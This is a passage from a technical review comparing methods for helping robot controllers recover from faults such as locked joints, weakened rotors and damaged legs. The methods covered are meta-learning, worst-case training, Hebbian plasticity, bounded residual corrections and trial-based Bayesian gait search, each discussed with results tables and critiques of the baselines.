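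These are the average scores for keeping to the commanded speed:

| Locked joints | "Fault-free" reference | Single-task training | Meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The single-task controller is a weak baseline, since it nearly fails with one locked joint. A fixed policy trained on all the faults would have been more informative, but the table doesn't include one. Wu and colleagues also plot results for five other methods and report only a modest lead over the closest, an earlier meta-learning method that infers the fault from recent data.

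The loss on the healthy robot is unknown because the fault-severity results start at one locked joint. The reference column does not show it either, because a robot without faults should score the same in every row, but the reference falls from 0.91 to 0.59. The paper does not explain this drop.

**Changed mass and weak rotors.** Zhou and colleagues report the cost on the normal machine more clearly. Their quadrotor has to fly through a series of waypoints as fast as possible. They compared it with a domain-randomised policy and with four specialists, each trained for one mass. The flight times on a track with a sharp turn were:

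| Mass | Specialist for that mass | Domain randomisation | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 g | 1.54 s | 2.63 s | 1.56 s |
| 330 g (normal) | 1.67 s | 2.53 s | 1.67 s |
| 440 g | 1.78 s | 1.85 s | 1.79 s |
| 550 g | 2.12 s | 3.07 s | 2.13 s |

On this track, training on other masses did not worsen MAVEN's performance at the normal mass. The domain-randomised policy was about 50% slower there, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to caution. The results of the specialist trained only at 440 g cast some doubt on that explanation. It flew the track in 1.97 seconds at 260 g, 1.67 at 330 g and 1.78 at 440 g, beating the randomised policy at every mass in the training range. A fixed policy can therefore be faster across that range than the randomised one was. However, the specialist crashed at 550 g, where the randomised policy completed the track.

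The comparison also varies two things at once. MAVEN receives a record of recent flight, while the randomised policy receives only the current observation and its previous command, which give it little information about the aircraft's mass. A randomised policy with memory would be a stronger baseline.

The weakened-rotor test used 100 random tracks. A policy trained only on the healthy quadrotor completed 69% of them when the rotor lost 30% of its thrust, 11% at a 45% loss and none at a 60% loss. The domain-randomised policy completed more than 96% at losses of up to 45%, but only 31% at 60%. MAVEN completed nearly all the tracks within the training range and still completed over 70% at a 60% loss. It also flew the healthy quadrotor well, even though the 20 training conditions covered only damaged ones, with five levels of damage on each of the four rotors.

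In real flights, one policy flew a quadrotor around the same track at 330 g, 440 g and 550 g. The quadrotor hovered between runs while someone attached magnets to add mass. The runs took 2.68, 3.22 and 3.52 seconds, close to the simulated times. Zhou and colleagues also fitted smaller propellers to imitate rotor damage, and the quadrotor completed both test tracks even with about 70% less thrust on one rotor. They fitted the propellers before take-off, so the test does not show what happens when a rotor fails in the middle of a turn. MAVEN's inference ignores the order of its data, so just after such a failure, readings from the healthy quadrotor would count as much as new ones until fresh data replaced them. Separate policies handled added mass and rotor damage, and no test combined the two.

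**A heavier drone**

Cao and colleagues train three networks together. The first is the controller. The second learns a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If this quantity always falls as the machine moves, the machine settles at the target. The third network estimates from data how fast the quantity changes, so no model of the machine is needed. They call training these networks on one machine D-learning, and they extend it by using Reptile to train shared starting parameters across many sampled machines.

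Within the training range, the Reptile initialization roughly halved the time the pendulum needed to settle. In the three published cases, each run from a single initial position, settling time fell from 115 to 58 steps, from 176 to 106, and from 119 to 49. On the held-out pendulum, the Reptile initialization gave stable control after five adaptation iterations, which ordinary D-learning had not matched after 20. On the drone with 1.5 times the normal mass and inertia, it took ten adaptation steps to reach a level that took about 50 steps with D-learning trained for that drone. A controller trained with D-learning on one system and then fine-tuned was still below that level after more than 50 steps.

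All four varied properties of this drone are 1.5 times normal, which is exactly the edge of the ±50% training range, though the paper calls the drone out of distribution. The combination is still unusual, because only one drone in 10,000 would have all four properties in the top tenth of their ranges if the simulator drew them independently and uniformly. Physically, the change resembles an actuator fault, since every command has two thirds of its usual effect on the drone's motion.

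Cao and colleagues report that the controller also settles faster under normal conditions than ordinary D-learning and LQR, a classical controller designed from a linear model. They show this in plots but give no figure for any loss. They also trained ordinary D-learning on the same randomised machines with the same budget, and it failed to converge reliably on all three systems. In these tests, the variation helped only when combined with meta-learning. They did not run MAML for comparison because they estimated it would need over 900 GB of memory, far more than their hardware had, compared with at most 5 GB for Reptile.

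### Beyond the training range

The gains in these studies extend to disturbances somewhat larger than those used in training. The quadruped's speed score fell by 0.05 to 0.06 with each additional locked joint inside the training range and by 0.05 to 0.08 outside it, so it did not collapse suddenly at the fourth joint. MAVEN's success rate dropped more sharply as rotor loss rose from 45% to 60%, but by much less than the domain-randomised policy's.

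The distances are modest, however. The heaviest quadrotor was only 10% above the training range, and the largest loss tested on one rotor, 70%, is just below the limit for ordinary hovering. At the normal mass, the four rotors together can lift 3.5 times the quadrotor's weight. Each must lift a quarter of the weight in a level hover, so a rotor can lose up to 1 − 1/3.5, or about 71%, before ordinary hovering becomes impossible. A larger loss would need a different way of flying.

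All the held-out cases are also stronger or more numerous versions of the training faults. Wu and colleagues leave weak motors, power loss and freely swinging joints to future work. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* argues that controllers that infer the fault or adapt a learned model may do poorly on faults unlike those in training. Ordinary retraining is slower but makes fewer assumptions about the fault.

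An older experiment, in *Complementary Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Control* (Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020), came closer to testing new kinds of fault. It simulated an aircraft's fuel system and stored three policies, trained on faults in three different tanks. After a new random fault, the controller combined updates from the stored policies and then continued learning. It improved faster than ordinary retraining, but only about as fast when it had no stored policies. To keep the collection varied, the method retains the policies whose actions differ most from one another. The evidence is a set of reward curves that aren't broken down by fault, so it doesn't show how unfamiliar a fault can be before the stored policies stop helping.

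### Rare faults disappear in an average

Suppose 1 in 100 sampled plants has an actuator with a fifth of its normal strength (b = 0.2), and the rest are healthy. The fixed gain with the best average score is 1.002. With this gain, the damaged plant keeps 80% of its error at every step and scores −0.64, but the average score is a nearly perfect −0.006 because the damaged plant has only 1% of the weight.

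Worst-case training maximises the lowest score instead. A compromise, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), maximises the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. With a share of 2%, the damaged plant makes up half of what counts:

| Training goal | Gain | Healthy plant | Damaged plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.002 | 0.00 | −0.64 | −0.006 |
| Worst 2% | 1.15 | −0.02 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
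| Worst case | 1.67 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |

Worst-case training ruins performance on the healthy plant for a modest improvement on the damaged one. It also fails if the training set includes a fault that no gain can correct. For example, if a plant with b = 0 is added, the lowest score is −1 for every gain between 0 and 2, so it can't be used to tell good gains from bad ones in that range.

Adaptation can instead give a rare fault too much influence. As in the earlier example, one inner step fully corrects the controller for the healthy plant, so only the damaged plant affects the average score after adaptation. Meta-training then moves the starting gain to 5, however rare the fault is, which multiplies the healthy plant's error by −4 at each time step until the controller adapts. Whether a rare fault has too little or too much influence depends on how well the common cases recover, which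 is a good reason to check scores for each fault both before and after adaptation.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, applied the CVaR idea to MAML. After the model has adapted to each task in a batch, only the worst share contributes to the outer update. With five tasks and a share of 60%, for example, the three worst count. They tested it on curve fitting and image classification, not on controllers. In one test, a classifier had to tell 20 handwritten characters apart after seeing one example of each:

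| Training goal | Training alphabets, average | Training alphabets, worst task | New alphabets, average | New alphabets, worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.2% | 33.9% | 67.6% | 49.7% |
| Worst half | 99.6% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Worst case | 92.2% | 82.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |

Average accuracy was 99.2%, but accuracy on one task was only 33.9%. Worst-case training raised accuracy on that task by almost 50 points but lowered the average by 7 points. On new alphabets, both alternatives also had a higher average than ordinary training, so focusing on hard tasks does not always lower average performance.

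The same rule would fit a clone-based outer loop, which would adapt each clone to five disturbances, average its three lowest scores, and compare the mirrored clones on that average. With 20 adaptation episodes and one scoring episode per disturbance, each pair would take 210 episodes, 84 of which would not affect the update. Rare faults would also usually be absent from such a small batch. A fault with a 1% chance of appearing in each draw would be absent from 95% of five-draw batches.

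*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) avoids this waste by changing how tasks are sampled. Its method, RoML, learns during training which tasks produce low scores and draws them more often, so it needs a simulator that lets the designer choose the tasks. On simulated control tasks, discarding the easier tasks made learning fail entirely, while RoML consistently improved scores on the hard ones and sometimes raised the average too. RoML is added to an existing meta-learning method, and the paper does not test it with evolution strategies.

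A designer can also overrepresent failures in recorded data. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether an action will lead to a safety violation, using records from machines with different dynamics, including simulated robots with disabled actuators. Most of the records contained violations, so the network overestimated the risk at first, but less so as the robot gained experience. This caution cut violations by up to half on machines with unfamiliar dynamics.

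### Clones, gradients and context on equal terms

None of these studies compares clone-based meta-training with gradient and context-based methods on the same faults and the same number of episodes. Song and colleagues' robot trials come closest by comparing ES-MAML, which improved in 50 adaptation episodes, with policy-gradient MAML, which did not. But those trials didn't include a context-based method, which would infer the change from recent data, and the gradient method was an early one.

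Training budgets make it difficult to compare papers. MAVEN's policy for changing mass took 4.92 billion simulated time steps, about as many as 1,950 outer updates of ES-MAML with two tasks. After training, MAVEN needs no trial episodes. The training took only 35 minutes because thousands of simulated quadrotors ran in parallel on a graphics processor, so the number of simulated steps is a poor measure of how long training takes.

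*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Distribution of Exploration Parameters Learned by Evolution Strategies* (2018) assumed that meta-learning with evolution strategies uses data less efficiently than gradient-based meta-learning. The robot trials show that this is not always true during adaptation, when scores are noisy and episodes are few. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) found that evolutionary methods often did better than reinforcement learning when skills had to carry over to harder tasks, but did not test faults.

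*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) tested evolutionary and gradient-trained controllers on the same faults, changing the strength of all the motors in one leg. Each method learned a collection of different behaviours before the test, which used the best one without retraining. In a related test with gravity reduced to a quarter, the best evolutionary method lost 40% of its score and the reinforcement-learning methods lost at least 60%. Another evolutionary method, which had the same prior information as the reinforcement-learning methods, lost about as much as they did, so the best method's advantage may have come from the designer's description of useful behaviours. None of these methods trains a starting point for adaptation, so the result does not show how ES-MAML would compare.

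A fair test would give every method the same disturbance distribution and count the episodes in both loops. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) does this for the run-time loop by giving each search method nine runs on the same damaged soft robot and including the failed runs in the results.

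## Adapting without test episodes

To adapt with perturbed clones, a damaged machine has to try one untested set of parameters after another. The Minitaur tried 50. Other methods adapt the controller while the machine keeps working. Some use an evolution strategy only in training, to find rules for changing the network's connections during operation. Others freeze the trained policy and add a small correction to its commands when the reward drops.

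### A rule for every connection

A Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, changes the weight of a connection according to the activity of the two units it joins. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used the form

Δw = η(A·oᵢoⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D),

where oᵢ is the activity of the sending unit, oⱼ that of the receiving unit, and η a learning rate. The A term responds to both units being active together, the B and C terms respond to one unit each, and D is a constant push. Every connection has its own five numbers, and its weight changes at every time step.

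The evolution strategy perturbs these numbers instead of the weights, which start at random values in every episode. MAML does the reverse and trains the starting weights. Najarro and Risi also tried evolving the starting weights along with the rules, but this did not speed up training. Only the evolution strategy receives the score, not the rule. Because the score covers the whole episode, a rule that takes long to organise the network scores lower.

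In the one-gain plant, the only connection runs from the error x to the command u = −kx. With ηA = 0.5 and the other terms at zero, each step multiplies the gain by 1 + 0.5x². Suppose the actuator has lost half its strength, and the gain and error both start at 1. The gain rises to 1.5 and then to 1.69, and after three steps the error is 0.02, compared with 0.125 for a fixed gain of 1.

However, the same rule raises the gain on a healthy plant. A gust that sets the error to 1 takes the gain from 1 to 1.5, and a second gust takes it to 2.25, where the plant is unstable. The rule responds to activity, whether or not the controller is doing well. A usable rule needs terms that counteract the growth of the weights, or a limit on their size.

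### The quadruped with a damaged leg

Najarro and Risi trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its network had 12,288 connections with five rule coefficients each, or 61,440 in total. Each update compared 500 candidates by the distance they covered in 1,000 time steps, averaged over a healthy robot and one with a damaged right front leg. If each candidate walked once in each body, an update took 1,000 episodes, compared with 12,600 for ES-MAML with two tasks.

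The baseline was a network of fixed weights, which the same evolution strategy trained on the same two bodies. Damage to the left front leg appeared only in the test. These are the average distances over 100 episodes:

| Body | In training? | Hebbian rules | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

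On the unfamiliar damage, the Hebbian network walked more than six times as far as the fixed one, which did not reach the 100 units that counted as walking. On the healthy robot, however, the Hebbian network travelled 34% less far than the fixed one. Najarro and Risi suggest that the Hebbian rules may need longer training because they have five times as many parameters.

The result for the unfamiliar left leg is also less reliable than it appears in the table, because the figures come from the best controllers for each body in a single training run, and performance on that leg varied widely. Najarro and Risi expect that reliable transfer would require training on many random kinds of damage. The test damage was a mirror image of the training damage, so the result is weak evidence about other faults.

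Adaptation was fast. The robot performed well even when its weights were frozen after 30 to 80 time steps of updates. After all its motors were held at full output for 100 steps, it recovered in about 50. After a third of the weights were set to zero for one step, the network rebuilt them within a few steps, which a fixed network cannot do. Damage to the rule coefficients, however, would persist, and these take up five times as much memory as the weights.

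### Whether the changing weights are learning

Hebbian rules have also worked on a physical robot. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) evolved them in simulation for a six-legged robot with 18 joints. To stop the weights from growing without limit, they divided every weight in a layer by the largest one after each update. In simulation, the Hebbian network trained about as well as a fixed network and slightly worse than an LSTM, a network with a memory. On the real robot, the best Hebbian controller walked at about 7 cm/s, while the fixed network and the LSTM barely moved in 20 seconds.

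Leung and colleagues also report that a gecko-like robot could cope with uneven ground and damaged legs that it had not encountered in training. They did not randomise the simulator for any of the networks, which makes the Hebbian result more impressive. But randomisation is the usual way to deal with the gap between simulation and reality, so the fixed network may have been a weak baseline.

Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, extended the leg-damage test. They trained a simulated quadruped with a healthy body and with either front leg shortened, then tested it with a rear leg shortened. A fixed policy trained with PPO did significantly better on the bodies from training, but the Hebbian networks did better on the unseen ones. This result, from 15 training runs, agrees with the 2020 result. However, they did not compare against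 a fixed network trained with an evolution strategy, so part of the difference may come from the training method.

Other experiments by Dittrich and colleagues raise doubts about whether the changing weights are a form of learning. On HalfCheetah, the weights of a network that updated at every step oscillated in time with the stride. When they paused the updates, the robot stumbled. They conclude that evolution had tuned the weights and body to move together rather than producing a mechanism for learning. The stumbling seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that the weights can be frozen after 80 steps. One possible reason is that Najarro and Risi left the quadruped's weights unbounded, while Dittrich and colleagues rescaled them after every update.

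The weights settled when they were updated every fourth step, using activity averaged over ten steps. Pausing the updates then did little harm. After a collision with a 50 kg pendulum, the weights changed briefly and returned to their earlier values. In the leg-damage test, however, they kept oscillating even with slower updates and longer averaging. The Hebbian networks may therefore have coped with unfamiliar damage because their gait works on different bodies, rather than because the updates produced new weights for each body.

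### Temporary plasticity on a finished controller

In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?*, Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues (2025) started each run with the trained weights, let them change during the run, and restored the original weights afterwards. They used a genetic algorithm, not an evolution strategy, to train a small simulated wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot had to turn right at the junction if a light was on and left if it was off.

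At run time, connections between units that were active together grew stronger, at the rate

N_e = N · max(0.2, F),

where N is a base rate and F the robot's current fitness, a score for how well it is driving and how near it is to the goal. A running average of past activity smoothed the changes, and no weight could exceed 2 in size.

With the rate N set to 0.002, the robot reached its goals after the background light had dropped to a tenth of its training level, where the unadapted controller failed. But in the original bright light, the same rate made the robot turn left immediately and get stuck near a wall. In a separate test with obstacles in the corridors, Hammami and colleagues used a rate 133 times lower. The robot reached both goals with zero, two or four obstacles, while the unadapted controller succeeded only with none.

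A rate that suits a large change can ruin behaviour when little or nothing has changed. The formula makes this worse, because the weights change fastest when the robot is doing well. The rate is 0.0018 at a fitness of 0.9 and 0.0004 at a fitness of 0.1. Hammami and colleagues conclude that the controller needs a way to detect change and to turn plasticity off when there is none. Their evidence is limited, because they ran the obstacle test only once for each combination of maze and turn and chose the rates by hand.

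### A bounded correction to a frozen policy

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, leave the trained policy unchanged and send the machine the command

a = π(s) + a_res,

where π(s) is the frozen policy's command and a_res a correction. The name refers to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that makes fast adjustments to movements. They used neither an evolution strategy nor faults in training.

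The correction works as follows.

1. Before deployment, record the joint motions of the healthy machine over its stride.
2. During operation, estimate the current point in the stride and compare the joints with the recording. Their errors in position and speed form the error signal r.
3. Turn the joint measurements into 2,500 fixed random features, and filter them so that they respond mainly to recent changes. Call the result Φ.
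4. Compute a correction as a weighted sum of Φ, and adjust the weights in proportion to r·Φ.
5. Limit the correction for each joint to 0.15, and suppress it if, over all joints together, it opposes the policy's command.
6. Scale it by a gain that depends on recent reward.

Separate weights handle four parts of the stride. Some weights adapt quickly and fade, while others change slowly and retain what they have learned. If a fault persists, an offline regression can copy what the slow weights have learned into a fixed add-on for that fault.

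In the one-gain plant with a half-strength actuator and a frozen gain of 1, an error of 0.2 needs a command of −0.4, but the policy sends −0.2. A correction of −0.15 reduces the remaining error from 0.1 to 0.025. With an error of 1, the policy's command would need an extra −1, so the same correction only reduces the remaining error from 0.5 to 0.425. Limiting the correction keeps a wrong one from doing much harm, but it also prevents a correct one from repairing a large error.

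Yu and colleagues' Minitaur coped with a weak leg by dragging that leg forward. A method that compares the machine with its healthy motion and pulls the joints back towards the healthy stride is also unlikely to find such a gait.

### When the correction starts

The trigger uses a running average of the reward. At each step, the new average is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the newest reward. The gain rises when this average falls well below its best value so far and decays otherwise. In the implementation, a drop of 0.3 below the best average counts as a fault, and so do 100 steps without improvement.

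A healthy machine can meet either condition. A robot already running at a steady top speed meets the 100-step condition because it has nothing to improve. Enough noise in the reward can trigger the drop condition. If independent errors give each reward a standard deviation of 0.5, the running average has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Over a few thousand steps, the best average will be about three standard deviations, or 0.34, above the typical one, so even a typical average will count as a drop.

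Jayasinghe and colleagues tested different thresholds and smoothing factors. These settings changed the results moderately, and none was best at every severity. They ran the tests on faulty machines, so the results do not give a rate of false triggers.

They also describe a gate for the healthy machine, which compares the average reward with a healthy value recorded beforehand. With this gate, the correction changed HalfCheetah's healthy score by less than 0.5%. They claim the correction does no harm to the healthy Ant and Humanoid either, but give no healthy scores for them. It is unclear whether the gate was active in the fault tests, so the version that recovered best from faults may not be the one that left HalfCheetah's healthy score nearly unchanged. A steep slope or a headwind could also lower the reward without any fault.

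### Results by machine and severity

The main tests used three simulated machines and one moderate level of each fault. The table gives average scores over 30 runs. One comparison policy was trained on random faults, and another learned to infer the fault from recent data.

| Machine and fault | Frozen policy | Trained on random faults | Infers the fault | Frozen policy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
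| HalfCheetah, weak motors | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 7,239 |
| HalfCheetah, damped joints | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah, high friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 19,517 |
| Ant, weak motors | 4,542 | 5,278 | 3,128 | 5,622 |
| Ant, damped joints | 3,816 | 4,001 | 3,376 | 4,728 |
| Ant, high friction | 3,796 | 3,528 | 2,207 | 4,551 |
| Humanoid, weak motors | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 13,981 |
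| Humanoid, damped joints | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, high friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 19,825 |

The correction improved on the frozen policy in every row. Inferring the fault worked better on HalfCheetah with weak motors or damped joints, but it did worse than the frozen policy on the other two machines. The Ant's gains are less certain. Assuming the 30 runs were independent, its gain under high friction is only about 1.6 times the standard error.

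Jayasinghe and colleagues report an overall improvement of 66% for HalfCheetah and 53% for Humanoid. Adding up the results for the three faults in the table gives the same figure for HalfCheetah but 67% for Humanoid. The results leave out the scores without faults, so they do not show how much of the lost performance came back.

The correction sometimes hurt performance when faults were severe. On HalfCheetah, it helped at every level tested, including motors at 40% strength. On the Ant, it helped at every level of motor weakness but did worse than the frozen policy at some of the most severe levels of damping and friction. The Humanoid also did worse with the correction under some severe faults. Its motor and damping faults affected only the hips, knees and ankles, because similar faults in all the joints made it collapse almost at once with or without the correction.

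Jayasinghe and colleagues tested the design on HalfCheetah with one part removed at a time. With weak motors, the score fell from 7,239 to 5,843 without the reward-based regulation and to 6,216 without the filtering. Removing any other part lowered the score by at most 350 points, which is within the noise of 30 runs. Under high friction, the version without separate fast and slow weights scored slightly higher than the full one.

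### Controlling the direction of the correction

In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, a later paper from the same group, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) focus on how strongly the correction should act. For each joint, they multiply the correction by a factor below 1 if its sign is opposite to that of the policy's command. The overall gain grows with the shortfall in reward.

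In simulation, they changed the machine 500 steps into a run and counted the steps until the smoothed reward had regained half of its loss:

| Machine and change | Frozen policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 quadruped, motors at 76% | Over 4,500 | 3,962 |
| Go1 quadruped, 15% more mass | 1,950 | 168 |
| Go1 quadruped, 2.1 times the friction | Over 4,500 | 189 |
| Cassie biped, 1.4 times the friction | 2,800 | 142 |
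| H1 humanoid, 15% more mass | 298 | 116 |

The direction check contributed most. On the heavier Go1, recovery took 3,367 steps without it and 168 with the full design. In the friction test, an unrestricted correction never reached the halfway mark. With a size limit, recovery took 3,834 steps, and adding the direction check reduced this to 448. Also scaling the correction by recent reward reduced it only slightly, to 409. Quadrupling the number of features did not help the full design.

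The check assumes that the policy's command still points in the right direction. If an actuator becomes twice as strong, the one-gain plant needs only half the usual command, so the correction must oppose the policy's command. If a fault reverses the actuator, the correction must always oppose that command. The check weakens the correction in both cases.

Weak motors remained difficult. The Go1 scored 13,520 with the correction, compared with 9,562 for the frozen policy and 18,260 for PEARL, a meta-learning method trained on varied dynamics. Training for disturbances in advance therefore helped more than the correction with weak motors, although the correction did better than PEARL with added mass or friction.

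The evidence from real machines is weak. On a robot arm with weakened actuators, average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps over ten trials. The paper highlights this 19.5% reduction, but it is only about as large as its standard error. A wheeled robot recovered in 86 steps instead of 1,000, but this was a single trial, and Jayasinghe and colleagues present it only as a check that the method can run on that robot. They also had to calibrate the gate for each machine.

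### What each method needs from the machine

| | Perturbed clones | Evolved Hebbian rules | Temporary plasticity | Bounded correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal after the fault | One score per episode | Activity in the network | Activity and current fitness | Reward at each step and a healthy recording |
| Reported speed | 50 episodes on the Minitaur | 30 to 80 steps in simulation | Within one run in simulation | 116 to 3,962 steps in simulation |
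| On a healthy machine | No change until adaptation starts | Weights change constantly | Weights change constantly | A false trigger adds a correction |
| How to undo it | Reload the stored parameters | Restart from random weights | Reload the stored weights | Remove the correction |

Hebbian rules require the least from a robot in the field because they need no measure of success. Without one, however, they cannot respond to a new goal that isn't apparent from the robot's observations. Scoring perturbed clones would provide the missing information. The bounded correction would detect the lower reward but still pull the robot towards its old motion. It also needs a reward at every step, and on the Minitaur that kind of measurement required a motion-capture system.

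False observations are a risk for all these methods, but the risk is greater when observations change the weights directly. A Hebbian network that receives a manipulated reading sends a wrong command and may also store the error in its connections. The bounded correction also learns from joint readings, but its bound limits the additional harm. None of the studies tested an evasion attack.

Being able to undo a change easily helps only if someone notices that the change was a mistake. A Hebbian network has no healthy set of weights to return to during a run, and after a restart the robot has no working gait for the first few dozen steps. The correction fades by itself when the reward returns to normal, so a brief false alarm does little harm.

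A reward trigger could also signal when a clone-based controller should reload its prepared starting point, which the one-gain example had to do before every new fault. False alarms would then be much more disruptive, because a healthy robot would interrupt its work for 50 trial episodes, and a starting point like the gain of 2 would make it swing until the adaptation had finished.

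## Searching at run time without training on disturbances

Song and colleagues improved the Minitaur's gait in 50 trial runs, starting from parameters they had trained to adapt. A search can also start from an ordinary controller trained without disturbances. If this worked as well in as few trials, meta-training and its thousands of simulated episodes per update would be unnecessary. Two recent studies search this way, one on damaged soft robots and the other on a large pretrained robot policy.

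### Nine trials on an unfamiliar body

In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Siyuan Zhang gives a simulated soft robot with failed actuators nine runs to find a better gait. Each robot is a grid of five by five cells, which can be empty, rigid, soft or actuators. The controller uses no sensors. It sends actuator i the command

uᵢ(t) = 1 + 0.5 sin(2πft + φᵢ),

where 1 is the neutral command, f is a fixed frequency and the phase φᵢ sets the actuator's timing. The search changes only the phases, so it has at most 25 numbers to choose. A fault holds 20% of the actuators at neutral.

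The damaged robot first runs with its original gait, which scores J₀ and does not count towards the nine trials. After q trials, its result is

max{J₀, J₁, …, J_q}.

The robot can always return to the original gait, so the recorded gain is never negative, although individual trials can perform worse than that gait. A trial still counts if the simulation becomes unstable, and Zhang does not repeat it. Each body has two damage patterns, and its score is the lower of the two results, so a body cannot score well because of one easy pattern.

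Zhang developed the search on 75 bodies and ran the main test on 75 new ones, sealing the new set before simulating any damage on it. Zhang also fixed the criteria for success in advance for the comparisons with two of the rival methods. Zhang added the other three rival methods after the main method's results on the new bodies were known, but fixed their settings before running them on those bodies.

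### How the search picks a trial

The main method is a form of Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried gait and also how uncertain that prediction is. If the prediction is μ, its uncertainty is s and the best score so far is y, the expected improvement is

EI = (μ − y)Φ(z) + sΦ′(z), with z = (μ − y)/s,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ′ its density. (Zhang also subtracts a small constant from μ − y.) Suppose the model predicts that one gait will score 0.1 below the best, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another 0.3 below, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Their expected improvements are 0.0004 and 0.084, so the search tries the gait with the worse prediction, because it has a much better chance of a large gain.

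The first three trials change the original phases at random, on scales of 30, 75 and 120 degrees. For each of the other six trials, the search picks the most promising of 2,048 candidates, half spread over all possible phases and half close to the best gait so far.

Random search and Sobol search, which spreads its trials evenly, ignore the scores when choosing new gaits. The cross-entropy method (CEM) and CMA-ES sample small batches and shift towards the better candidates. The TuRBO-style method also fits a Gaussian process, but searches only a limited region at a time. These are the results on the 75 new bodies:

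| Method | Bodies improved under both damage patterns | Average lead of the main method | Bodies on which the main method did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 69 | – | – |
| TuRBO-style | 55 | 0.10 | 52 |
| CMA-ES | 35 | 0.23 | 60 |
| Sobol | 34 | 0.26 | 61 |
| CEM | 32 | 0.23 | 57 |
| Random | 27 | 0.31 | 59 |

The main method gained 0.51 on average, or about five cell widths of extra travel. Its lead over the TuRBO-style method is within the margin of error. After three trials, both methods had gained about 0.1, no more than a few random changes might produce. After six trials, the main method had gained 0.36 and the TuRBO-style method 0.24, while the methods without a Gaussian process had gained 0.15 to 0.17.

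CMA-ES is an evolution strategy, so its weak result matters for the methods in the earlier sections. With batches of four, nine trials allow only two full generations. The initial step size was also a quarter of a cycle, so about a third of the phases move further than that and little of the original gait remains. A smaller step might have worked better. The test did not include batch hill climbing, which the Minitaur used.

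### Repair or ordinary tuning

Some of the gain came from improving a mediocre gait rather than compensating for damage. Zhang notes that the original gait is a reference point, not the best possible gait. One damaged robot travelled 34.6 cell widths after the search, compared with 21.3 before the damage. On 13 of the 75 bodies, the damage pattern that counted toward the result had not lowered the score. On the other 62, the search recovered 66% of the total loss, but the median recovery per body was only 42%.

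The conditions were also easier than on a physical robot, because every trial started from the same position and the same gait always received the same score. When Zhang replayed the chosen gaits with small timing errors, the average gain fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. But this did not test how well the search selects gaits when the scores are noisy, as they were on the Minitaur.

Zhang also measured how far the robots' material stretched. Almost half of the trial gaits (656 of 1,350) stretched it more than the damaged robot's original gait had. Accepting only final gaits that avoid this extra stretching would keep 49% of the gain but would not prevent the stretching during the trials.

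The ranking of the methods may not hold everywhere. When Zhang removed a tenth of the cells from the development bodies, the main method improved 71 of the 75 bodies and clearly beat a standard version of TuRBO, but it was not the best on an obstacle course.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

Zhang's search starts from a single gait. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) instead gives a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits. The map sorts gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground and keeps the fastest one found of each type. To fill it, a computer repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes some of its 36 parameters at random and simulates the result. This took 40 million simulated runs and about two weeks on one computer. The same number of runs would cover about 2,600 outer updates on the Minitaur, at the 15,300 episodes per update estimated earlier.

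After damage, the robot searches the map by Bayesian optimisation. Each gait's simulated speed is the first prediction of its real speed, and a Gaussian process models the difference between the two. If a gait that relies on a broken leg is slow when tested, the predictions for similar gaits also fall. The search stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

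On the physical robot, with one of four kinds of leg damage, the search typically took eight trials and about a minute. The new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 m/s for a standard hand-designed gait on the damaged robot. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because nobody had adapted it to the damage.

Cully and colleagues built the map with an undamaged simulated robot and sampled no faults. They prepared for damage by collecting many different ways to walk, much as Gajewski and colleagues trained clones to behave differently. Without this preparation, ordinary Bayesian optimisation over the 36 original parameters found no working gait.

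Zhang's search worked without a map, but it began from a gait that still moved the robot and changed only the timing of the actuators. A search over all 36 parameters without a map has no such guidance. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) describes a more recent method that does not need anyone to reset the robot between tests. The method chose better final gaits in all three classes of damage tested.

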